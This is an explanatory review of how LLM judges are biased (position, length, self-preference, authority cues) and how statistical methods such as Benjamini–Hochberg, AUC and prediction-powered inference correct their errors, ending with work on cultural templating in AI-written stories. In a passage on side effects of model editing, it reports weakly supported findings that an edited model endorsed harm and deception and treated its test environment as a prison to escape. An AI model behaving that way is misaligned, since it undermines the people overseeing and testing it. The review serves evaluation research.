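
*Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between a machine learning study and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects. In cases where it chose correctly in one order but picked the flawed study when the order was reversed, it identified the flaw in 92% of its explanations for the correct choice.

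Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability in the study when it judged the same items again (0.992 out of 1), but it was also the most biased towards one position.

### Length bias

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To test for bias, researchers can pad an answer without adding information and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this with 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of the list each one contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.

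Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of the summaries instead of padding them. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were about 14 words longer on average. The models then rewrote each summary until it was about a tenth as long as the article. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference was about one word. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since 14 words is enough to include another fact.

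Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias had become small, because the correlation between the verdict and the answers' difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. For the first drafts of the summaries, this correlation was about 0.25. The different tasks may explain the contrast, but these correlations also mix bias with quality. A judge could be biased towards length and still show no correlation if the longer answers in the test happened to be worse. It would be more convincing to pad answers without improving them and check whether the verdicts change.

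### Self-preference

A judge may rank its own model's answers highly because they are better. A fair test for bias therefore has to compare the judge's rankings with a separate measure of the answers' quality.

One approach is to compare the judge with other judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The researchers defined self-preference as

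D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

D is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. For example, if the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, D is 1. The average D was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this bias.

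This may be due to factual errors rather than favouritism. A model that is wrong about a drug will include the error in its own answer, then rank other answers higher if they contain the same error. No doctor ranked the answers, so the study can't show whether a model or the seven that disagreed with it were right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. Among answers that failed a criterion, they divided the rate at which the judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. On coding tasks, this ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 was right on 97% of the criteria, and a ratio of two small error rates can easily be large, so its result is less alarming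 than it looks. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges had ratios only slightly above 1.

These failures may also be ordinary errors, since a question that a model answers wrongly is probably hard for it to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading questions that it had got wrong, Llama 4 Scout gave its own answer an average 35% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave another model's wrong answer. Across 16 mostly older models, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, but some remained, including in several of the larger models.

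Telling a judge who wrote something can also affect the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list, so that judges couldn't recognise a model by its writing style. Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference once the researchers had accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Choices labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 out of 7 on average, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, whether or not the labels were true.

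The evidence for favouritism that looks deliberate is thus fairly weak, but a researcher comparing models should still avoid using one of them as the judge. That model's answers may get an advantage, even if only because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. Pombal and colleagues also found that some judges favour other models from their own family, so a judge from an unrelated family is a better choice.

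### Authority and other cues

Authority bias is a tendency to change the score because an answer appears to have a respected source. The test is to add a citation or attribution while leaving the substance of the answer alone. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this as part of a study of seven biases, using 4,500 questions and a scale from 1 to 10. They made one version of each cue to raise scores and another to lower them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge they studied most closely, the average changes included:

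| Cue | Version meant to raise the score | Version meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Academic citation | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Reported opinion of other reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Claim about how carefully someone revised the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |

Adding a plausible citation to an answer hardly raised its score. Saying that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score, and saying that 87% had found it unhelpful lowered it much more. All seven judges in the study, which were models from 2024 and 2025, changed their scores more in response to negative cues than to positive ones. Negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

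A researcher usually wants the judge's own assessment of the text, so it makes sense to remove attributions and other people's ratings before judging. Still, it isn't always clear that a judge is wrong to react to them. If 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, that is evidence about its quality, and a judge that can't look up a citation has reason to discount a doubtful one.

### Making test pairs without human labels

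Human preference labels are expensive, and people often disagree. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, instead starts with a good answer and makes a worse copy of it, so the correct verdict is known in advance. The program makes copies in five ways:

- It removes sentences from the end.
- It shuffles the sentences.
- It changes the numbers.
- It deletes names.
- It adds repeated sentences, which tests for length bias because the worse answer is now longer.

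The judge sees each pair in both orders. BabelJudge then combines the results into a reliability score:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

Accuracy is how often the judge picks the original, and consistency is how often its verdict is the same in both orders. Δ is the difference in the original's win rate between the two orders, and v is how often the judge picks the padded answer.

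KC tested a version of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. In English, its accuracy was 0.815, its consistency was 0.63 and its Δ was 0.07, which gives a reliability of 0.70. It chose the padded answer only 7.5% of the time. Its reliability was lower in Swahili, at 0.55, but the test used only ten original answers per language.

The overall score is less useful than its parts. The length penalty is zero unless the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time, so a judge that prefers them 40% of the time gets the same length penalty as one that never does. The other weights are also fairly arbitrary.

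The basic idea is still good, because anyone can easily run such a test on their own material before trusting a judge. But the test only works if each change makes the answer worse, and shuffling a list of unrelated tips may not. The faults are also crude, so a judge that passes may still miss subtle errors or answers that don't quite fit the reader's culture.

### What happens inside a biased judge

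Xu and colleagues also looked for the source of bias in the internal activity of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. Their method had three main steps:

1. They recorded the judge's activity at each layer as it finished reading an answer, and again for the same answer with a misleading cue.
2. From the pairs where the cue had changed the score substantially, they estimated a direction v in which the cue typically shifted the activity.
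3. They added a multiple of this direction to the activity h at one layer while the judge read a normal answer, so that h became h + αv, and let the judge continue to its score.

This lowered the scores of normal answers as if the cue had been there. Subtracting the direction while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score close to its original level. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

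So shifting the activity along this direction is enough to cause or remove the bias. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may normally arise in another way, since other routes through the network might have the same effect.

The directions can also help predict unfair scores. Given one answer whose score a cue had lowered and one that the judge had scored fairly, a simple predictor based on the directions could tell which was which 82% of the time. The test used three benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions. A language model that read only the text was right 63% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

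Other research uses a judge's internal activity in similar ways. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a small classifier trained on this activity and 256 human labels predicted people's preferences better than a majority vote over five verdicts. It also beat a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to predict from a single reading whether a verdict would change if the answers swapped places, which could remove the need to judge every pair twice. Outsiders can't use these methods on closed models.

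### Do the usual remedies work?

**Swapping the order.** Zheng and colleagues suggest judging each pair of answers in both orders and counting a win only if the verdicts agree. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judgements and can leave many pairs undecided. Randomising the order needs only one judgement per pair and favours neither model on average, but it hides part of the difference between them. For example, if a judge decides by position in half of the pairs and prefers model A in 80% of the rest, model A will win only 65% of all pairs.

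Zarei and colleagues found that allowing ties and having the judge consider each criterion before choosing reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But greater consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent.

**Writing a detailed rubric** can reduce a judge's self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on simple instructions, judges showed much less of it with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons, but about as much as with pointwise scores. On a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, self-preference still changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. Rubrics also didn't remove self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study. Rubrics are probably most useful when a program can check their criteria, in which case the researcher may not need a judge at all.

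*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) popularised having several different models vote as judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent judges really are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

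n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

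These results make panels look slightly worse than they are. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a researcher without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best. The average judge was right only about 67.5% of the time, so the panel was still better than a judge chosen at random.

Panels work best against biases that differ between judges. For example, Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families reduced self-preference, because most of its members came from a different family than the model that wrote the answer. A panel can't correct a bias that all its members share, such as the stronger reaction to negative cues that Xu and colleagues found in all seven judges, or supply knowledge that they all lack. In these cases, researchers need some human labels, which they can also use to correct the judge's results statistically.

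## How can a finding be confirmed when the judge makes mistakes?

A finding that rests on an LLM judge can be false because of chance, or because the judge makes more mistakes on one group of texts than on the other. Statistical tests on held-out data protect only against chance. A false finding caused by uneven mistakes looks more convincing as the number of outputs grows. Researchers need some labels from people to correct for these mistakes.

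### Controlling the false discovery rate

A program that tests many hypotheses has to correct for those that pass by chance, but the Bonferroni correction is so strict that it also rejects many true ones. Someone auditing a model can usually accept a few false findings, so they can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

The standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995. With m hypotheses and a target rate of q, it works as follows:

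1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with the threshold (i/m) × q.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold, and report all hypotheses up to that rank.

For example, with five hypotheses and q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
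| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |

The first three pass. Without any correction, four would have passed, and with the Bonferroni correction only the first would have.

The threshold rises with rank because a longer list can contain more false findings without increasing their share. If all five hypotheses were false, an average of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 of them would pass a cut-off of 0.03. When three pass, 0.15 is 5% of the list.

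This 5% is an average over many lists, so a particular list can contain more false findings or none. It also doesn't mean that each finding is 95% certain. The evidence for a hypothesis with a p-value of 0.021 is much weaker than for one with 0.001, although both are on the list.

### What AUC measures

A small p-value shows that a difference probably exists, but not how large it is. Kempf and colleagues measured the size of the difference by how often a judge picked the expected model. Pope and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC). A judge scores how well each model's answers fit the description of model A. The AUC is the probability that a random answer from model A scores higher than a random answer from the other model, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the judge can only guess and 1 if it always scores model A's answers higher.

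Suppose two answers from model A score 80 and 60, and two from model B score 70 and 30. Pairing each of model A's answers with each of model B's gives four pairs. Model A's answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

With enough answers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. By Pope and colleagues' formula, a single test at the 5% level requires an AUC of about 0.61 with 80 answers, but only 0.55 with 400. A judge with an AUC of 0.55 barely does better than guessing, and few users would notice such a difference.

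### Recovering planted personas

Pope and colleagues designed their method to check what else changed when someone modified a model. They first group the prompts by meaning into contexts, either by clustering their embeddings or by using a dataset's existing categories. For each context, GPT-5 proposes one hypothesis, and a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, tests it blind on held-out prompts from the same context. The researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results at q = 0.05. They also calculate the AUC on answers from other contexts to see whether the difference is general or limited to one subject. The process costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

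To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as each of 36 personas, such as someone who was interested in music, opposed immigration or believed in Hinduism. They compared its answers with those of the same model without the instruction. The prompts asked whether the model would make certain statements, and for each persona the researchers counted only answers to prompts about the other 35 traits. The method therefore had to identify the Hindu persona from its answers on subjects like music and immigration.

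On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. The mean AUC was 0.94 within a hypothesis's own context and 0.88 across the others. In 65% of the contexts, the hypothesis named the planted persona, and every run had at least one such hypothesis. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which hypotheses counted as naming the persona. On a sample of 60, it agreed with one researcher 83% of the time and with another 77%, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

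Some personas were much harder to find than others. The wish to influence the world appeared in the hypotheses from 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model tended not to adopt that view. Yet statements against LGBTQ rights were among the best prompts for revealing other personas, doing so 87% of the time. Prompts about views that a model would never express can therefore be useful.

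A high AUC does not confirm that a hypothesis has named the persona. Hypotheses that failed to name it still averaged 0.90 within their context and 0.82 across contexts, only somewhat below the 0.96 and 0.92 for those that named it. Pope and colleagues found that the hypotheses that missed the persona typically described related but less specific traits.

Another reason is probably that the instruction also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, while the unmodified model often pointed out that it was an AI. A hypothesis that mentioned only this difference would separate the two models well for any of the 36 personas. So a significant hypothesis with a high AUC can still misdescribe what changed.

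GPT-5 also tends to combine several differences in one hypothesis, such as tone, topic and attitude to risk. If one of them is enough for the judge to recognise the model, the whole hypothesis passes, including any parts that are wrong. Testing each part separately would reveal the wrong ones, but would require more judgements.

### Side effects of three real changes

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three modified models. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model by training it on reasoning R1 had written. Pope and colleagues made the second by editing ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, an example of unlearning.

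The prompts came from three collections: statements about personality and values, openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete, and questions about common misconceptions. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Values (of 135) | Sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
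| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Distillation changed the model most. The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also stayed on topic more and was less willing to endorse harm or deception. An existing test of how likely a model is to agree with a statement did not detect some of these changes. On statements about narcissism, the probability of agreement changed by only 0.04, but a hypothesis about how the model discussed them had an AUC of 0.90. The distilled model analysed the statements, whereas the original bluntly accepted or rejected them.

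The edited model had stranger side effects. One edit changed Abel Seyler's place of death in the model to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and when completing sentences about film actors, it described them as exiles and political prisoners. It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires. On the agreement test, its scores moved by only about 0.015 on average.

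Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model more often endorsed harm and deception, but the evidence for this is weaker. For example, one hypothesis was that the model saw its test environment as a prison to escape from. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58 in its own context and 0.49 in the others, so it described a slight tendency on one subject and did not help the judge elsewhere.

For the unlearned model, where there was little to find, none of the 135 hypotheses about values passed in any run, and their average AUC was 0.50. The researchers used 400 judgements per hypothesis, compared with 120 for distillation, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that the method rarely reports differences that don't exist, though comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner test because nothing could have changed.

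The unlearned model got worse at completing sentences. It left blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors, even on subjects unrelated to Harry Potter. The effect was small, with an average AUC of 0.59 for the hypotheses that passed. Someone who had used only the prompts about values would have missed it.

The number of confirmed hypotheses also depends on the judge. When the researchers repeated the analysis with three judges, the changes ranked in the same order each time, with distillation first and unlearning last. But for the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per collection passed with Qwen3-Next, 17 with GPT-5 nano and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A hypothesis can fail because it is false or because the judge can't recognise the behaviour it describes, and the p-value doesn't show which.

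### How uneven mistakes create a false difference

A judge's mistakes are measurement errors, like those of a medical test, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a judge checks stories for cultural errors. If the true rate of errors is θ, the judge flags a share θ × sensitivity of the stories correctly. The stories without errors make up a share 1 − θ, and it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − specificity of them. Adding the two gives

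observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

In an invented example, a judge checks stories about two cultures for errors. For each culture, 20% of the stories contain an error and the judge's specificity is 0.95. But the judge's knowledge of culture A is much better, so its sensitivity is 0.9 for culture A and only 0.5 for culture B.

- Culture A: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22%
- Culture B: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 14%

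The judge reports a gap of 8 percentage points that doesn't exist, making it seem that stories about the culture it knows less about contain fewer errors. With 1,000 stories per culture, chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 300,000 times, so the finding would easily pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The judge can also hide a real gap. If 40% of the stories about culture B contained errors, the judge would report 23%, almost the same as for culture A.

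Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For culture A this is 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%, and for culture B it is 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%, so the false gap disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Medical researchers have used it to estimate from imperfect tests how common COVID-19 was.

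The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If a researcher used the average sensitivity of 0.7 for both cultures, the formula would give 26% for culture A and 14% for culture B, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 12.

A judge's error rates can differ even between pairs of models. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 predict which answer users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, had preferred. They measured specificity, the share of wins by Claude Opus 4's opponent that the judge also gave to the opponent. It was 0.64 when the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.47 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this variation may be chance, because each estimate came from fewer than 50 comparisons.

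Small samples are the correction's main weakness. Suppose people label 100 stories about culture B and find errors in 20, of which the judge flagged 10. The estimated sensitivity is 0.5, but with only 20 cases the true value could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.7. The corrected error rate would then range from 36% at a sensitivity of 0.3 to 14% at 0.7.

### Combining human labels with judge labels

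Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It needs a small random sample with labels from both people and the judge, and a large sample with labels from the judge alone. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 1,000 stories about culture B. People then label a further 100 stories and find errors in 23, while the judge flags 16. The judge's rate is 7 points too low on the labelled stories, so the corrected estimate is 14 + 7 = 21%. Human labels alone would have given 23%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge flagged 16% of the labelled stories but 14% of the large sample, which suggests that the labelled stories happened to contain more errors than usual.

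A refined version called PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a number λ calculated from the data. If the judge is no better than guessing, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

The table uses formulas from Chen and colleagues to compare the methods on the invented example, with 100 human labels and 1,000 judge labels per culture. It shows the standard error, the typical size of the random error, in percentage points.

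| Method | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correction formula | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.5 | 3.5 |

For culture B, the correction formula is worse than discarding the judge's labels. PPI++ is the best method for both cultures, but it helps much less for the culture where the judge is less accurate. A researcher who wants equally precise results for both therefore has to collect more human labels for that culture.

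Chen and colleagues proved that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the correction formula. They also proved that no other standard method can beat PPI++ when the labels are yes or no.

They then tested the methods on the Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as human labels and checking the results against all of them. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. In several cases, including both judges' comparisons of Claude with a Qwen model, intervals based on a judge's uncorrected labels never contained it. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The correction formula's intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a number between 0 and 1.

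But the 40 to 50 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide, by the usual formula. The judges seem to have added nothing here because they were too poor at predicting which answer people would prefer.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. Even with unlimited judge labels, each human label can count for at most

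1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels. If the judge's labels agree with the human ones less often than the tested model gets answers right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge that is right 90% of the time marks the answers. The judge will flag about 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but also about 95 of the right ones, so about two thirds of the answers it flags are actually right. Combining 100 human labels with any number of this judge's labels would estimate the model's accuracy at most as precisely as 134 human labels alone.

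The limit also matters for research on rare failures. If 2% of a model's answers are reckless, the judge's labels must match people's on more than 98% of answers before using the judge can reduce the human labelling needed by more than half. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, as when the judge only has to determine whether the doctor in a story is a woman.

In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half in nearly every case. The main exception was when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. Today's judges are far more accurate, but so are the models they judge, and the limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

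Even a judge that usually agrees with people can rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with 85% agreement can score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low, so the ranking is guaranteed to be right only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

A judge's mistakes can even reverse the ranking of the models. Suppose the judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every tested model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. A model then loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

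These methods also assume that the human labels come from a random sample of the texts being studied. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions require researchers to choose what to label without regard to earlier results. Labelling only the stories that look suspicious would break this rule. Labels for one culture can't safely be used to correct the results for another. Chen and colleagues say that moving to new cultural settings still needs research.

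### Doing without human labels

Several methods try to correct a judge without human labels, but each has to assume something that only human labels could confirm.

Researchers can estimate each judge's error rate from how often several judges agree. The usual calculation assumes that the judges err independently, but the nine judges in Kohli's panel did not. When judges make the same error, the calculation counts their shared answer as correct. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) traces such errors to shared training data, designs and prompts.

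Another approach is to remove a known bias from the judge, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a set of summaries that people had rated. People also gave longer summaries higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.79, so removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best ones. The same correction helped on a different dataset, where length was unrelated to quality.

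Bias-bounded evaluation offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, start with a batch of answers, D, and make a copy, D′, in which one answer has changed in a way that shouldn't affect its score, such as its formatting. If M(D) is the list of final scores, the method guarantees that

Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ

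In words, the probability that the change moves the scores by more than τ is at most δ. The researchers used τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 for their main results. The method has three steps:

1. Make many such changes and measure how much the scores typically move. Call this Δ.
2. Pull every score towards a central value μ, so that a score x becomes αx + (1 − α)μ. The factor α has to be small enough that αΔ√(2/δ) is less than τ.
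3. Add a small amount of random noise to the scores.

Suppose reformatting an answer typically moves its score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, α must be below about 0.18. If the central value is 5, a score of 9 becomes 5.7 and a score of 4 becomes 4.8. Reformatting now moves the scores very little, but a real five-point difference has also shrunk to less than one point.

The guarantee therefore comes from compressing the scores. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so a method that added almost none would still satisfy it. Compression doesn't change the order of the scores, so if formatting had raised a bad answer's score above a good one's, the bad answer would still be ahead before the noise was added.

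Feuer and colleagues tested four older judges, including GPT-4o-mini, on a benchmark of 500 questions. The new scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings. As they say, this is a sign that the method preserves useful information, but the method preserves the judge's bias in the rankings just as well.

They acknowledge several other limits. The guarantee applies to one judge and one batch of answers. It covers the biases the researchers measured and any others no larger than those, so it fails if they overlook a larger one. It also assumes that they estimated Δ correctly from a limited number of changes.

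The method can help show which gaps between a judge's scores mean little because reformatting alone could produce them. But it only deals with how stable the scores are, and Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. A judge that doesn't know a culture may overlook the same error however the story is formatted, and the method would not correct its scores because they would be stable.

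## What cultural bias have these methods found?

Researchers use the term "cultural bias" for several different faults, and a method that detects one of them can completely miss the others.

| Fault | Invented example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness across cultures | Stories about Norway and Ghana have the same plot with different names | Remove the names and other local words, then compare what remains |
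| Stereotype | Characters from one country are poor far more often than characters from others | Count the traits that stories give to characters from each group |
| Factual misrepresentation | Wedding guests eat a dish that nobody in the region would serve at a wedding | Ask people who live there to mark the errors |
| Unequal treatment | A model approves a loan for only one of two applicants with the same finances | Change one detail of an application and compare the decisions |

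Fixing one fault can make another worse. A model that avoids all local detail will produce few stereotypes and few factual errors, but its stories will be the same wherever they are set. A single score for cultural bias would therefore be hard to interpret.

### Stories for 193 nationalities

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adapting a story to a culture. In templated localisation, the model inserts cultural markers into a story that is otherwise the same for everyone. These are words, such as names, foods and places, that signal a culture. For example, a customer who gets too much change in a shop returns it, whether he is Mark buying a sandwich in Chicago or Biren buying a samosa in Bangalore. In holistic localisation, the culture also shapes the plot, setting and values. Biren might instead be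 a tired driver in Mumbai who turns round to return a bag that a passenger left behind.

To find out which kind language models produce, the researchers asked five models to write a children's story in English about a given topic for a child of a given nationality. They used 193 nationalities and 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition. Most of the topics came from research on how values differ between cultures. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, five for each combination of nationality and topic. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 12B.

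The researchers first ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each nationality, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). In its standard form, the NPMI of a word w and a culture c is

NPMI(w, c) = log(p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))) / −log p(w, c)

Of all the words in the stories, p(w) is the share that are w, p(c) is the share that come from stories for culture c, and p(w, c) is the share that are w and come from those stories. The numerator is the ordinary pointwise mutual information, which is positive if the word is more common in the culture's stories than in the whole collection and 0 if it is equally common in both. The denominator reduces the advantage that rare words would otherwise have.

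For example, suppose the stories contain a million words, 100,000 of them in stories for Indian children. "Samosa" occurs 200 times, 150 of them in the Indian stories, and the name "Aarav" occurs 30 times, only in the Indian stories. With natural logarithms, the pointwise mutual information is 2.0 for "samosa" and 2.3 for "Aarav", so the rarer word ranks higher. After normalisation, "samosa" scores slightly higher, at 0.229 against 0.221. A word like "the", which is equally common in all the stories, scores 0.

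The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to recognise the nationality from the complete story.
2. For each nationality, mask the k% of words with the highest NPMI, and increase k until the classifier can only guess.
3. Measure how similar the remaining text is across nationalities.
4. Repeat the comparison with the same number of random words masked.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.968 on GPT-4o-mini's complete stories, compared with 0.005 for guessing. Masking the top 11% of words reduced the score to the level of guessing. The figure was also 11% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 9% for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma, and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Masking random words reduced the score more slowly, so the clues to nationality are concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary.

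These percentages count distinct words, so they don't show how much of each story the masking removed. The classifier had also trained only on complete stories, where it could rely on easy clues such as names without learning subtler ones. A classifier trained on masked stories might still recognise many nationalities.

### Is there a shared template?

The classifier would also fail if the masked stories had nothing in common, so its failure doesn't prove that they share a template. Bhatt and colleagues therefore measured how similar the stories on each topic were to each other. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of four-word sequences that occur in both stories, divided by the number that occur in at least one. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini:

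| | Stories for different nationalities | Stories for the same nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stories | 0.0161 | 0.0217 |
| Cultural markers masked | 0.0206 | 0.0247 |
| Random words masked | 0.0080 | 0.0224 |

Masking the markers made the stories for different nationalities 28% more similar, while masking random words made them less similar. The other four models showed the same pattern. The phrase "There lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" appeared in stories for 192. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly use templated localisation.

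However, the overlap is tiny. Two equally long stories with a similarity of 0.0206 share about 4% of their four-word sequences, up from about 3% before masking. Two copies of a form with different names filled in would share most of these sequences. Even stories written from exactly the same prompt shared only about 5%, so the measure misses shared plots when the stories tell them in different words.

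Part of the increase is also automatic, because "a boy named Arjun" and "a boy named Timmy" become identical once the names are masked. This would happen with human-written stories too. The comparison with masking random words doesn't rule this out. Random masking halved the similarity between nationalities but barely changed it within them, which suggests that it removed different words for each nationality. This breaks up phrases the stories shared, so almost any sensible choice of words would do better. Applying the method to human-written children's stories from many countries would be a more useful control.

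Comparing the two columns gives better evidence. Stories for different nationalities were 74% as similar to each other as stories for the same nationality before masking, and 83% after. So apart from the markers, nationality made only a modest difference to the wording. This supports the idea that the models adapt stories mainly by changing a limited set of words, but showing that the stories share a plot would require comparing their plots.

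### One plot for 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) compared plots by reading the stories. In January 2025 they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all, using prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

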